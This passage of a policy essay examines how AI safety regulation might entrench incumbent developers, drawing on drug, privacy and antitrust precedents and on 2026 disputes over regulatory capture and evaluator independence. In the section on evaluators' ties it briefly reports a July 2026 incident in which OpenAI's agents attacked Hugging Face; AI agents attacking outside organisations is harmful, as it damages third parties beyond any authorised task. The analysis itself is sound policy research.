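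In the 1960s a small coal company accused the miners' union and the large coal producers of agreeing on high wages partly to drive out small mines. The large mines were mechanised, so a wage increase added less to their cost per tonne than to that of the small mines. The economist Oliver Williamson analysed the case in 1968, and his reasoning holds whether or not the accusation was true.

Unlike a cost per unit, a flat testing fee doesn't change the cost of serving one more customer, so existing firms have no immediate reason to raise prices. The fee protects them by keeping newcomers out, and its effect on prices may take years to appear.

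Delay also hurts newcomers more than established developers. A start-up with $120 million in the bank that spends $10 million a month uses up a quarter of its money during a three-month review, while an established developer keeps selling its last model. The OECD says new firms already find it harder to raise money, and cites research in which more than 60 percent of new entrants failed within five years. If approved testers are scarce, the order in which they test models also matters. Even a neutral tester might finish testing an established company's model sooner, because the tester's staff already know how that company documents its work.

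Grandfather clauses let incumbents keep existing products under the old rules while newcomers must meet the new ones. These clauses are often reasonable, since few people would want every old tower block rebuilt to the latest earthquake standard. But they can also undermine the rule's purpose. Becker and Henderson (2000), whose work the OECD reviews, found that exempting old chemical plants from American air pollution rules kept those plants running longer and slowed the improvement in air quality.

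The same could happen if an AI rule exempted models already on sale, because customers might stay with an older model that has weaker safeguards. The damage would probably be smaller than with chemical plants, since AI models go out of date within a year or two. But developers would have a strong reason to present each new model as an update of an exempt one. The OECD suggests shorter exemptions, with less time for older equipment that firms were about to replace anyway. An AI rule could apply the same logic by exempting existing models for six months, or until any major retraining if that comes sooner.

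### Standards that open-weight models cannot meet

A developer cannot control published copies of a model, so any rule that requires it to recall a model, monitor all use or close accounts bans open-weight release, even if the rule never mentions open weights. Whether a rule has this effect depends on its drafting. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, but the final version covered only the copies the developer controlled.

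Excluding open-weight models would affect competition even if every remaining developer paid the same compliance costs. Many companies can offer the same open model from their own servers, so they compete on price. A start-up can build a product on an open model without depending on a supplier that may later launch a rival product. Open models are only a few months behind the best closed models, so they also limit what closed developers can charge for anything but their newest models. A ban would remove that limit for every closed developer.

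The extra risk of a model that its developer can't recall may still justify a ban. The two camps also don't divide neatly into large and small firms, since Meta, one of the world's largest companies, has published some of the best-known open models.

It is more useful for an official to ask whether the standard requires a result or a particular design. The OECD's example is a rule that makes factories fit scrubbers to their chimneys. A limit on emissions would protect the air just as well and leave room for cheaper methods. For AI, a rule that the developer must monitor all use prescribes a design. A rule based on results could instead require that skilled testers with $1 million and two months fail to get a working attack out of the model, even after retraining it. An open-weight developer can at least try to meet that standard.

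One way to try is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them the missing knowledge. The result is promising for small models, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and frontier models may be able to work out more of it themselves. A design rule would have barred the developer from publishing the model however well the filtering worked.

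### Safety limits that kept out generic drugs

Gated access gives a developer a safety reason to refuse particular customers. If one of those customers is a rival, the developer can use the restriction to hinder competition, as American drug companies have already done with safety limits.

The FDA limits how some dangerous medicines reach patients. Thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, went on sale in the United States in 1998 as a treatment for a complication of leprosy, but its maker, Celgene, could supply it only through a controlled programme. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA broader powers to require such programmes, which can restrict a drug to certified doctors and pharmacies.

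A company that wants to sell a generic version has to prove that its copy works in the body like the original. To do that, it needs a few thousand doses of the original, which it would normally buy from a wholesaler. A controlled programme prevents this, so the generic company has to ask the original maker, which stands to lose most of its sales to the generic. Several makers refused, saying the safety programme did not allow them to sell. Mylan, a generic company, sued Celgene in 2014, saying it had been trying to buy samples of thalidomide for about ten years. They settled in 2019.

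The 2007 law already forbade companies to use these programmes to block generics, but it gave generic companies no quick way to get samples. By 2018 the FDA had received more than 150 inquiries from generic companies that could not get them. In a 2014 study, the economist Alex Brill estimated that misuse of the programmes cost the country $5.4 billion a year in lost savings. The generic industry's trade association paid for the study, so the figure is probably towards the high end.

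Congress responded with the CREATES Act in December 2019. A generic company can now sue an original maker that refuses to sell it enough samples on reasonable commercial terms. If the drug is under a restricted programme, the generic company must first get the FDA's authorisation, which confirms that it can handle the drug safely. The maker then has 31 days to deliver. A court can order the sale and, if the maker had no legitimate reason for the delay, make it pay up to the revenue the drug earned in the meantime. Without that last provision, a maker might have earned more from another year of monopoly than it paid in fines.

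The Act kept the safety programmes but stopped the incumbent from deciding whether a competitor was safe enough to sell to. An AI regulator could do the same. If a cyber model is available only to approved customers, someone other than its developer should decide within a fixed time whether a competing security company qualifies, using the same criteria as for every other applicant.

The drug case is a good argument for equal terms and for access to test a model's safety. But a rival that can query an AI model freely may train its own model on the answers. A developer could still reasonably forbid its customers to copy the model, even though the law encourages generic companies to copy a drug once its patents have expired.

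### When the leading developer loses

The routes described so far mostly favour large firms over small ones. A restriction on only the most capable model instead hurts the leading firm and helps its rivals, at least at first. Suppose the leader's new model would bring in $200 million a month more than its old one, and the government blocks it for three months. The leader loses $600 million, and some of its customers go to rivals whose weaker models are still on sale. Those rivals also get three months to catch up, which would erase most of a four-month lead.

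The effect on the leader then depends on whether its rivals face the same restriction. If their next models reach the same capability and also wait three months, the leader recovers part of its advantage. If the testers learnt enough from the first case to finish the second in two weeks, the rivals benefit from the leader's longer delay. If the government clears the leader and then tightens the standard, the leader may end up better off than with no test at all.

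The order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 in June 2026 covered one company's model, so its immediate effect was probably to send customers to that company's competitors, some of which were also large incumbents. An official therefore can't infer from a firm's size or its past support for regulation whether it gained from a particular restriction. The official has to list the firms that each restriction covers, the firms that can serve the same customers while it lasts, and the date it ends.

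### Studies of drugs, apps and cotton dust

Drug regulation is the closest precedent for requiring approval before release. Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, estimated how FDA rules had changed research productivity at American drug companies of different sizes, with size measured by research spending. Drug research was getting harder in many countries, so he used the trend in Britain to estimate what would have happened without the American rules. He called the reductions in productivity at smaller companies "devastating". The largest companies had only moderate reductions and apparently benefited overall, because the sales they gained from reduced competition were worth more than the research they lost.

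This is strong evidence that approval rules can favour large firms without anyone intending it, provided Britain is a fair comparison. Britain also tightened its drug rules in the 1960s, after thalidomide, so the method measures only the effect of the extra strictness of the American rules. The finding doesn't settle whether the FDA's rules were worth having, since they also kept bad drugs from reaching patients.

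The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018 and gives more recent evidence. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019 and found that the law caused about a third of the available apps to leave and that the number of new apps fell by half. Many apps that leave a store have few users, and some may have left because they misused personal data, which the law was meant to prevent. The fall in new apps is more worrying, because nobody can tell in advance which of the missing apps would have become popular. The study relies heavily on comparing the periods before and after the law, so other changes in the app market could account for part of the result.

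Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked the companies that supply more than 27,000 websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018, the websites were using 15 percent fewer suppliers for European visitors. They tended to keep the biggest ones, such as Google and Facebook, and a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17 percent. By the end of 2018 both changes had mostly disappeared overall but persisted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. Estimating the lasting damage therefore required data from well after the first month, broken down by category.

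Share prices offer a faster measure. In an event study, a researcher compares a firm's return on the day of some news with the return that the rest of the market would lead one to expect:

$$AR_t = R_t - (\alpha + \beta R_{m,t})$$

$R_t$ is the return on the firm's shares on day $t$, $R_{m,t}$ is the return on the whole market that day, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how the firm's shares usually move with the market. If a firm's shares normally match the market but fall 3 percent on a day when the market falls 1 percent, the abnormal return $AR_t$ is minus 2 percent. If the shares of large firms rise when a court upholds a costly rule, investors probably expect the rule to hurt smaller rivals more.

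American limits on cotton dust, which causes lung disease in textile workers, took effect in 1980, and the Supreme Court upheld them in 1981. *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation* (Maloney and McCormick, 1982) used monthly returns for fourteen textile firms over twelve months and found that their shares had done better than expected. This suggested that a rule could raise the profits of the firms it regulated.

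Hughes, Magat and Ricks (1986), in *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used daily returns around seventeen events in the rules' history. No single event moved share prices significantly. Taken together, the returns suggested that investors expected the rules to hurt the industry or leave it unaffected, and the best estimate was that cotton firms had lost about 23 percent of their market value. They found no advantage for larger cotton firms.

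The second study deserves more weight because the first used monthly returns, which reflect all the other news of that month, and only fourteen firms, few enough for one or two lucky ones to affect the result. But the second study's estimate is also imprecise, and a later study found differences by firm size. In *Economic Consequences of OSHA Cotton Dust Regulation*, Feroz, Haag and Raab (1995) compared what firms earned with the assets, equity and costs they used between 1974 and 1991, rather than looking at share prices. Surviving firms became more efficient after 1981, large ones more than small ones. Among the textile mills in their data, the number of small firms fell from 81 to 46 (43 percent), while the number of large firms fell from 21 to 16 (24 percent).

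In clothing, however, large and small firms disappeared at about the same rate. A firm could also drop out of the data because it had changed its main line of business. Imports were rising throughout the period too. Feroz and colleagues add that their figures don't allow a proper test of statistical significance. Survivors would also be expected to look efficient once the inefficient firms had gone. After three studies, economists still could not say with confidence whether the cotton dust rules had helped large firms.

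Other research gives more reasons for caution about event studies. McWilliams and Siegel, in *Event Studies in Management Research*, tried to replicate three published ones and warned that weak research design can lead to false conclusions. *Anticipated versus Realized Benefits* compared share-price predictions about a change in American trade law with individual firms' later gains from it, and found the predictions poor. Event studies are also harder to apply to frontier AI, because a developer without listed shares has no daily price to study, and a listed one such as Alphabet earns most of its money from other products.

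### Indicators to collect

Officials should start collecting figures before a rule takes effect so they have a baseline. They also need a comparison with firms or places that the rule doesn't cover, as Jordan had in the California airlines and Thomas had in Britain. That is difficult for frontier models because the same few developers sell nearly everywhere. With so few firms, one merger or one very good model can change every market share, so interviews with companies that gave up on a release may be more useful than more precise market-share figures.

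| Indicator | What it could show | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost as a share of revenue, by size of firm | Smaller developers carry a heavier burden | The first year includes set-up costs; a dangerous model needs the same test whoever made it |
| Number of new developers reaching the frontier each year | The rule discourages entry | Training has become dearer; chips or investors are scarce |
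| Time from application to decision, for old and new firms | The process favours established developers | Experienced firms send better documents; some newcomers' models are riskier |
| Firms with revenue just below a threshold | The threshold discourages growth | Coincidence, which is likely when there are few firms |
| Combined market share of the largest developers | Rivals are losing ground | The largest developers have better products |
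| Price for a fixed level of capability | Weaker competition, if the price falls more slowly than before | Chips or electricity cost more; earlier prices were below cost |
| Share of use that goes to open-weight models | The rule excludes a type of product | Closed models have improved faster; the open ones failed a fair test |
| Refusals of access to competitors | A safety list is serving a commercial purpose | The competitor has poor security, or the developer is short of computing capacity |
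| Share prices when officials announce the rule | Investors expect it to help certain firms | They saw it coming, or other news arrived the same day |

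## Look for incumbent influence on the rule

A claim of regulatory capture is about how a rule was made, so the evidence has to come from drafts, letters, meetings and payments, not from market figures.

### What counts as proof

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask anyone who alleges capture to show three things:

- An account of the public interest that somebody could prove wrong. "The public wants safe AI" is too vague. The break-even inequality would do, because a critic can dispute every number in it.
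- A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's. This needs a baseline, such as an earlier draft or the advice of an independent panel.
- Action by the industry, intended to produce the shift and effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Stigler thought researchers should infer a policy's purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss reject this because nearly every regulation benefits someone, so a researcher looking for a winner will find one. A motive isn't enough to show influence either, since most companies would like weaker rules or fewer rivals.

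Some well-known evidence fails this standard. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. He wrote that the commission created to supervise the railroads satisfied the public while supervising almost nothing, and would come to share the railroads' view as it aged. The letter records only the prediction of one man with a stake in the outcome, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof of capture. Someone would still have to check what the commission did.

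In 1992 the economist Kip Viscusi observed that large textile firms had stopped asking for changes to the cotton dust rules once they complied, and inferred that they valued the rules as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rules could also have survived because of inertia, public support or the difficulty of changing any American law. Economists disagreed about whether the rules had helped large firms at all, so Viscusi needed much more evidence for his explanation than the firms' silence.

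Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest of any American case to proven regulatory capture, but they still find the airlines' action and intent hard to prove.

They accept that such a strict standard will miss some real capture, because companies rarely write down an improper purpose. They prefer that mistake to false diagnoses, which they think are far more common. An official drafting a rule doesn't need this level of proof. If a clause favours incumbents and protects nobody, the official can remove it without finding out who put it there. Proof matters when someone uses the word "capture" to discredit a whole rule or the people who support it.

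### Weak, strong and corrosive capture

Suppose a testing rule would bring the public a net benefit of $W$ if nobody interfered with it, and that industry influence reduces this benefit by $C$. Capture is weak if the rule is still worth having and strong if the public would be better off without it:

$$0 < C < W \ \text{(weak)} \qquad C > W \ \text{(strong)}$$

If $W$ is $2.5 billion a year and lobbyists win an exemption that costs the public $0.5 billion a year, the rule still leaves the public $2 billion a year better off. The remedy is to close the exemption. Repeal makes sense only if the damage exceeds $2.5 billion a year and nobody can repair the rule.

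Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, add that whether a rule is worth having is a separate question from how much of it the industry shaped. Developers could write an entire testing law that is still worth having, or insert a single clause that makes the law harmful. Moss and Carpenter suspect that weak capture is widespread and strong capture is rare.

Influence can also weaken a rule, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. They think this is now considerably more common than the use of rules to keep out rivals. In one of their plausible cases, from the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies stopped states from applying their own mortgage laws to national banks and federal thrifts. If corrosive capture is strong, repeal may give the industry what it wanted, and it may be better to replace the rule or the agency. The United States replaced its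 offshore drilling regulator after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

Historians have also rejected some accusations of incumbent influence. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasters, and later writers blamed established stations that wanted to limit competition. David Moss and Jonathan Decker examined the records and found essentially no evidence that the stations had applied improper pressure. Every major group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, supported the decision because it kept costs down and reception good. An investigator who read only the stations' letters would have seen that they asked for the decision and benefited from it, and would have wrongly concluded that their influence caused it.

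### Studies of the AI industry's influence

Nobody has yet shown all three elements for a major AI rule. Researchers have mostly studied how companies try to influence policy.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024. None of the experts then worked for a company that developed general-purpose models. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, which means steering officials towards some problems and away from others, as a way AI companies influence policy. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, the influence of industry money on universities in 10, and the selective release of information in 9.

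Most of the experts feared that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three interviews touched on using regulation against competitors. One expert said that developers weren't yet trying to create regulatory barriers to entry because they hadn't turned their models into successful businesses. Another thought such barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. The first argument is weaker now that the leading developers have large businesses to defend. Most interviewees thought that industry had not yet captured American policy on these models. The study is a useful record of expert opinion in early 2024, but the number of experts who mention a channel of influence does not measure how well it works.

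*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, lists 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, private meetings, political donations and officials who take industry jobs. Two researchers read each of 100 news articles and marked the mechanisms they found, ending up with 249 instances. The most common justification for industry's position was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15.

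Those arguments are what one would expect if industry mainly wanted less regulation. The numbers are fragile, though, because before discussing their disagreements, the two readers marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 articles and had none in common in 35. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the 25 articles the researchers collected themselves, but in 3 percent of the 75 they sampled from Reuters. The list also includes exaggerating what a technology can do and ignoring existing law, both of which may be wrong without being capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, so their call to treat it as an emergency goes further than their data.

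Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, used language models to extract the citations from 2,664 comments that American agencies received on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. These results count against the fear that companies would overwhelm officials with technical evidence that nobody else could match.

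Companies were no more likely than other commenters to cite their own work. About half of the self-citations came from 38 commenters, and civil society groups were the largest category in that group. This is fairly good evidence that companies do not dominate the written record with citations. It doesn't show whether officials were persuaded, and a company with first-hand data may not need to cite anyone. Tran and colleagues also point out that companies have other routes to influence, such as lobbying and testimony to Congress.

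Earlier research on American rulemaking in general found that businesses have more influence on final rules than other commenters. But a 2026 study of 854 federal rules found that in about two thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change. A company's name in the official explanation of a rule is therefore poor evidence that the company shaped the rule.

### Tracing a clause to its source

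Anyone who suspects that incumbents shaped a particular rule can work through the records in this order:

1. Choose a baseline draft from before the companies' main submissions, and list every later change that affects who must comply, what they must do or when.
2. Put next to each change the letters and comments that asked for it, with their dates. A request that came after the change can't have caused it. Include trade associations, because Wei and colleagues heard that they often lobby against rules on behalf of their larger members, and include everyone else who made the same request.
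3. Work out which firms gain from the change, using the competition test, and whether the public loses.
4. Check the lobbying records. American lobbyists file quarterly reports that name the client, the money spent and the bills and agencies concerned, but not which side the client took. Meeting diaries and freedom-of-information requests may fill that gap.
5. Look for staff moves, shareholdings and grants, and date them. A job offer made during the drafting matters more than one made three years later.
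6. Look for evidence against the suspicion, particularly firms that supported a rule at their own expense or opposed one that would have helped them.

One expert interviewed in 2024, a former congressional staffer, said that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, which raises only their competitors' costs. A developer that already publishes safety reports gives up little by supporting a law that requires them. Its support is stronger evidence that a rule serves the public when the rule would force the developer to change.

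California's vetoed SB 1047 shows how the method works. In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, and asked him to drop a proposed agency and to limit penalties on developers that had not yet caused harm. In August he largely made both changes and said publicly that he was responding to concerns from Anthropic and others. Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed even the amended version.

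The company's action and its effect are therefore well documented. The changes benefited every developer the bill covered, including Anthropic's rivals. The same round of amendments protected anyone who spent less than $10 million adapting another company's model, which helped smaller firms. This is poor evidence that Anthropic was trying to build a barrier to entry, but it could be evidence of corrosive capture if early penalties would have prevented disasters. Anthropic argued that holding developers responsible for actual catastrophes would work better while nobody knew the best safety practices. Whether the episode counts as capture depends on whether that argument was right, which lobbying records can't establish.

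Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became a co-founder and adviser of Mistral, a challenger in the AI market, and lobbied for a provision in the EU AI Act that would have exempted the company. The final Act kept duties for general-purpose models and gave only some open models a partial exemption, so he got at most part of what he wanted.

### The accusations of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that developers give outside evaluators desks and access badges in their offices. He gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as an example. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same commitment within a day.

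David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers and was previously the White House's lead AI adviser, replied on 13 September that the two companies should go ahead and slow down. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post. He argued that they held a duopoly at the frontier and so needed nobody's permission, and that if they demanded their preferred regulation first, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". He had accused Anthropic of pursuing capture through fear-mongering as early as October 2025. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) was still promoting that accusation in December.

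In May 2025 Sacks called loss of control and mass unemployment legitimate worries but said there was no evidence for the level of alarm. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* he says the fears are "becoming a panic".

By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this is at most attempted capture, because Congress had not adopted the proposals. Amodei made his action public himself. His critics would still have to show that the policy would hurt the public and that he intended it to serve Anthropic at the public's expense.

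Sacks judges the companies' sincerity by whether they slow down alone. This is reasonable to look for, because a pause costs money. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has since postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, which counts somewhat in its favour. But refusing a longer pause would not prove bad faith, given the commercial race that Amodei describes.

Sacks answers that no rival is close. But Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), which supports him, accepts that Meta's open models are only about four months behind, so the two companies could not pause for a year and keep their lead.

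According to the same article, it is suspicious that Amodei's essay calls for audits but omits product liability, which would cost Anthropic more as its sales grow. This is a good kind of argument because it compares the rule a company requested with one that would hurt it. But Anthropic had asked for liability after a catastrophe instead of early penalties in its letter on SB 1047, so the essay's omission is weak evidence that the company is avoiding liability.

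### The evaluators' ties

Sacks also wrote that METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The specific allegations vary a lot in quality.

The best-documented tie is to OpenAI. METR investigated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation had ended, which is consistent with METR publishing its findings in late August and news of the appointment coming on 9 September. But METR didn't say when OpenAI and Christiano began to discuss the seat, which is the date that matters. METR also has an older connection to Christiano, because it began as a team inside the Alignment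 Research Center, which he founded.

The staff tie to Anthropic is real but weak. Curi reports that one Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. Whether this matters depends on whether the person still owns Anthropic shares and works on Anthropic's models. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and that former lab staff are well suited to testing models. Both points are true and explain why such ties exist, but the ties could still do harm.

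METR says that it takes no funding from frontier laboratories, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits, which an evaluator needs and a developer could withdraw. That statement doesn't cover the laboratories' investors, whom Sacks mentioned. In 2024 METR received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which pools gifts from many donors. To find out whether Anthropic's investors fund METR, someone would have to compare a full list of METR's donors with a list of Anthropic's shareholders.

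Townhall tries to fill the gap by pointing to two wealthy donors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who invested in Anthropic and also fund AI safety groups. It says Moskovitz led Anthropic's first large funding round, but Anthropic's 2021 announcement says Tallinn led it and Moskovitz took part. Both men were funding AI safety work years before Anthropic existed, so they can't have started in order to raise the value of their shares. They do have a financial interest now, and groups that take their money should disclose it.

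The article's other examples concern Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September with a public warning. It says he took a scholarship from Moskovitz's foundation in 2022 and that groups supported through Tallinn's giving were the first to spread his post. Even if this is accurate, a scholarship four years earlier doesn't show that a donor arranged the resignation, and it has no bearing on whether METR's tests are sound.

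Other evaluators have interests too. The defence contractor Booz Allen sells evaluations, and its head of AI told Curi that many existing evaluations leave out critical components.

### Money against regulation

Companies that oppose AI rules have spent heavily. According to figures that Wei and colleagues cite, industry hired 85 percent of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023. They also report that many companies that publicly support regulation are much less supportive in private.

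The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have backed a political fund that, as Birhane and colleagues report, pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies". Anthropic has spent money on the other side, including $20 million in February 2026 for a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Tracing only Anthropic's or only Brockman's spending would miss that incumbents and their leaders have paid both to support regulation and to prevent it.

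People who accuse incumbents of regulatory capture also have interests. Wei and colleagues doubt that some of these accusations are sincere, because companies make them when it suits their business. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Sacks had kept stakes in hundreds of companies with ties to AI, and his spokeswoman denied any conflict of interest. Sacks's holdings don't refute his argument about duopoly, just as Anthropic's planned share sale doesn't refute Amodei's argument about danger.

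### Why an interested source can still be right

A short calculation shows how much weight an interested company's warning deserves. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new model is dangerous, and its developer says that it is. Let $a$ be the probability that the developer would say so if the danger were real, and $b$ the probability that it would say so if it were not. Then

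$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{a}{b}$$

A developer that gains from alarm might issue the warning 90 percent of the time if the danger is real and 60 percent of the time if it isn't. The ratio of these two probabilities is 1.5, which raises the official's estimate from 20 to about 27 percent. If the developer would issue the same warning either way, the ratio is 1 and the official learns nothing from it. The estimate should fall only if the developer is more likely to issue a warning when the model is safe, and a company is unlikely to behave that way.

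Suppose an independent laboratory repeats the test and also finds danger. If its test flags 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones, the estimated chance that the model is dangerous rises from 27 to about 77 percent. Nearly all of that confidence comes from the second test, but the official might never have ordered it without the company's warning. The calculation assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. If the laboratory relies on the developer's data or tools, its result is weaker evidence, which is the practical reason METR's ties matter.

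The same reasoning applies to a developer that calls its model safe and to an investor who calls the danger exaggerated. Nolan McCarty, a contributor to Carpenter and Moss's book, argues that even an honest regulator can look captured on complex subjects, because it depends on companies for specialised knowledge and its decisions may seem to favour industry. Such regulation is sometimes still better for the public than a ban or no regulation.

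## When developers agree among themselves to hold back

Congress could order the leading AI developers to delay their next models by six months, and they would have to obey. If the developers privately agreed on the same delay, they might break competition law, and customers who lost money could sue them for three times the loss. The private delay might protect the public equally well, but nobody outside the industry would choose how long it lasts, check the reason for it or have the power to end it.

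### Why a delay can count as a restriction of output

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains trade a little, so American courts forbid only unreasonable restraints. They treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, meaning that no justification will be heard. The standard examples are agreements among competitors to fix prices or limit output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes output restrictions as agreements to limit the production, development or availability of a product, and a joint promise to hold back new models fits that description.

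A hypothetical case shows why courts are suspicious. Two developers each plan to spend $4 billion on a new model, mostly to win customers from each other. A developer that waits a year alone saves the $4 billion but loses $10 billion in sales to its rival. If both wait, each saves $4 billion and loses perhaps $1 billion in sales. Waiting together therefore leaves each developer $3 billion better off and customers without the new models, even if those models would have been safe. So one would expect a company that wants a cartel to offer to slow down if its rivals do the same, just as a company that fears its own product would.

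For most other agreements, courts use the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The Supreme Court set out the modern steps in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018):

1. The challenger shows that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example through higher prices, lower output or worse quality.
2. The companies show that it also helps competition, for example by creating a product that none of them could offer alone.
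3. The challenger shows that the companies could get the same benefit in a less restrictive way.

Suppose several developers set up a joint laboratory and promise not to release a model until the laboratory has tested it. The challenger would point out that customers wait weeks for the model. The developers could answer that shared test results help lesser-known companies win business. The challenger might reply that the laboratory could publish its results and let each company choose its release date.

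The outcome depends heavily on which method the court uses. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), colleges had agreed to limit how many football games appeared on television. Although this was a plain limit on output, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason because a sports league needs some common rules to have any games to sell. The Court still struck down the limit. AI developers would find it harder to persuade a court to apply the rule of reason, since each can build a model without its rivals' help.

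### The engineers who banned bidding

The developers' obvious defence is that the delay makes people safer, but the Supreme Court rejected one like it in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978).

The Society had about 69,000 members, and its code of ethics forbade them to bid against each other on price. A client had to choose an engineer by reputation before discussing the fee. If they couldn't agree on the fee, the client could try another engineer, but could never compare prices before choosing. The Justice Department sued in 1972.

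The Society said that the ban saved lives. An engineer who won a job with a very low bid would spend less time on design and inspection. Clients couldn't easily judge the quality of a design, so careful engineers would lose business to careless ones, and the people under a collapsing bridge would have had no say in the choice of engineer. Amodei's argument about a race to the bottom has the same structure.

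The trial judge made no finding on whether bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court held that he didn't need to. The ban stopped customers from comparing prices, so it plainly harmed competition. Under the rule of reason, the Society could have answered that the ban also helped competition. Instead it argued that competition itself was harmful, a defence the Court called "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" (quoted in Felstead). In the Court's view, Congress had settled that question when it passed the Act.

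Justice Stevens, who wrote the opinion, accepted that competition may lead some suppliers to sell defective products. But he reasoned that exempting every good or service that can be dangerous would come close to repealing the Act, because there are so many of them. He said that anyone who thought engineering deserved an exception had to ask Congress for it.

Of the terms in the break-even inequality, an American antitrust court counts $L$, the loss from weaker competition, but not the harm avoided. An agreement that saved the public $5 billion in expected damage and cost it $2.5 billion could therefore be illegal. The engineers' case shows why a court might leave out the harm avoided. The engineers were deciding how much safety the public should buy from them, and they earned more if it bought more. Their ban also covered simple projects and experienced clients, where the danger was small.

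Some lawyers think AI could escape this precedent. Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient towards pauses triggered by a failed test, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mainly on outsiders. The victims of a collapsed bridge are outsiders too, so the difference is scale, and it's unclear how much that would matter to a court. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and so help competition. The engineers could have made a similar argument, that fewer collapses would mean more demand for bridges.

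Lawrence also relies on the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which allows a limit that a legitimate joint project needs in order to work. For example, developers who repair a shared software flaw together may need to keep it secret for two weeks. The argument is less convincing when slowing down is the whole purpose of the agreement, because there is no separate project for the slowdown to support.

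John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the developers had created a problem for themselves by how they described their agreement. They could have stressed joint work on safety protocols and presented slower releases as only a consequence. Under either description, a court should ask whether each company may release its model as soon as it has done the safety work.

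### The vote on plastic conduit

Courts are more sympathetic to joint safety standards than to joint delays, provided that the companies with most to gain don't control the result. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), steel conduit makers packed a standards association's meeting with new members to vote down a proposal to approve plastic conduit.

The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes an electrical code that many American states and cities adopt as law. A company that made plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, asked the association to approve it in the 1981 edition. Plastic was cheaper to install than steel and less likely to cause a short circuit. But the worry that it might give off toxic fumes if a tall building caught fire had a scientific basis.

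Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, joined with other steel interests to pack the meeting. They recruited 230 new members, including sales agents and a sales director's wife, and paid over $100,000 in fees and expenses. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how to vote. Plastic conduit lost by 394 votes to 390. The association found that the steel group had got around its rules without breaking them. A jury awarded the plastic company $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples.

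The Supreme Court upheld the verdict. It said private safety standards can benefit customers if experts judge products on their merits and the procedure prevents members with a commercial interest from biasing the outcome. The fumes may have been a good reason to exclude plastic conduit, but the steel makers won by filling the meeting with people who would vote their way. Similarly, open-weight models might deserve to fail a common safety test, but the developers of closed models shouldn't be able to decide that by sending more employees to vote.

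### When government involvement protects an agreement

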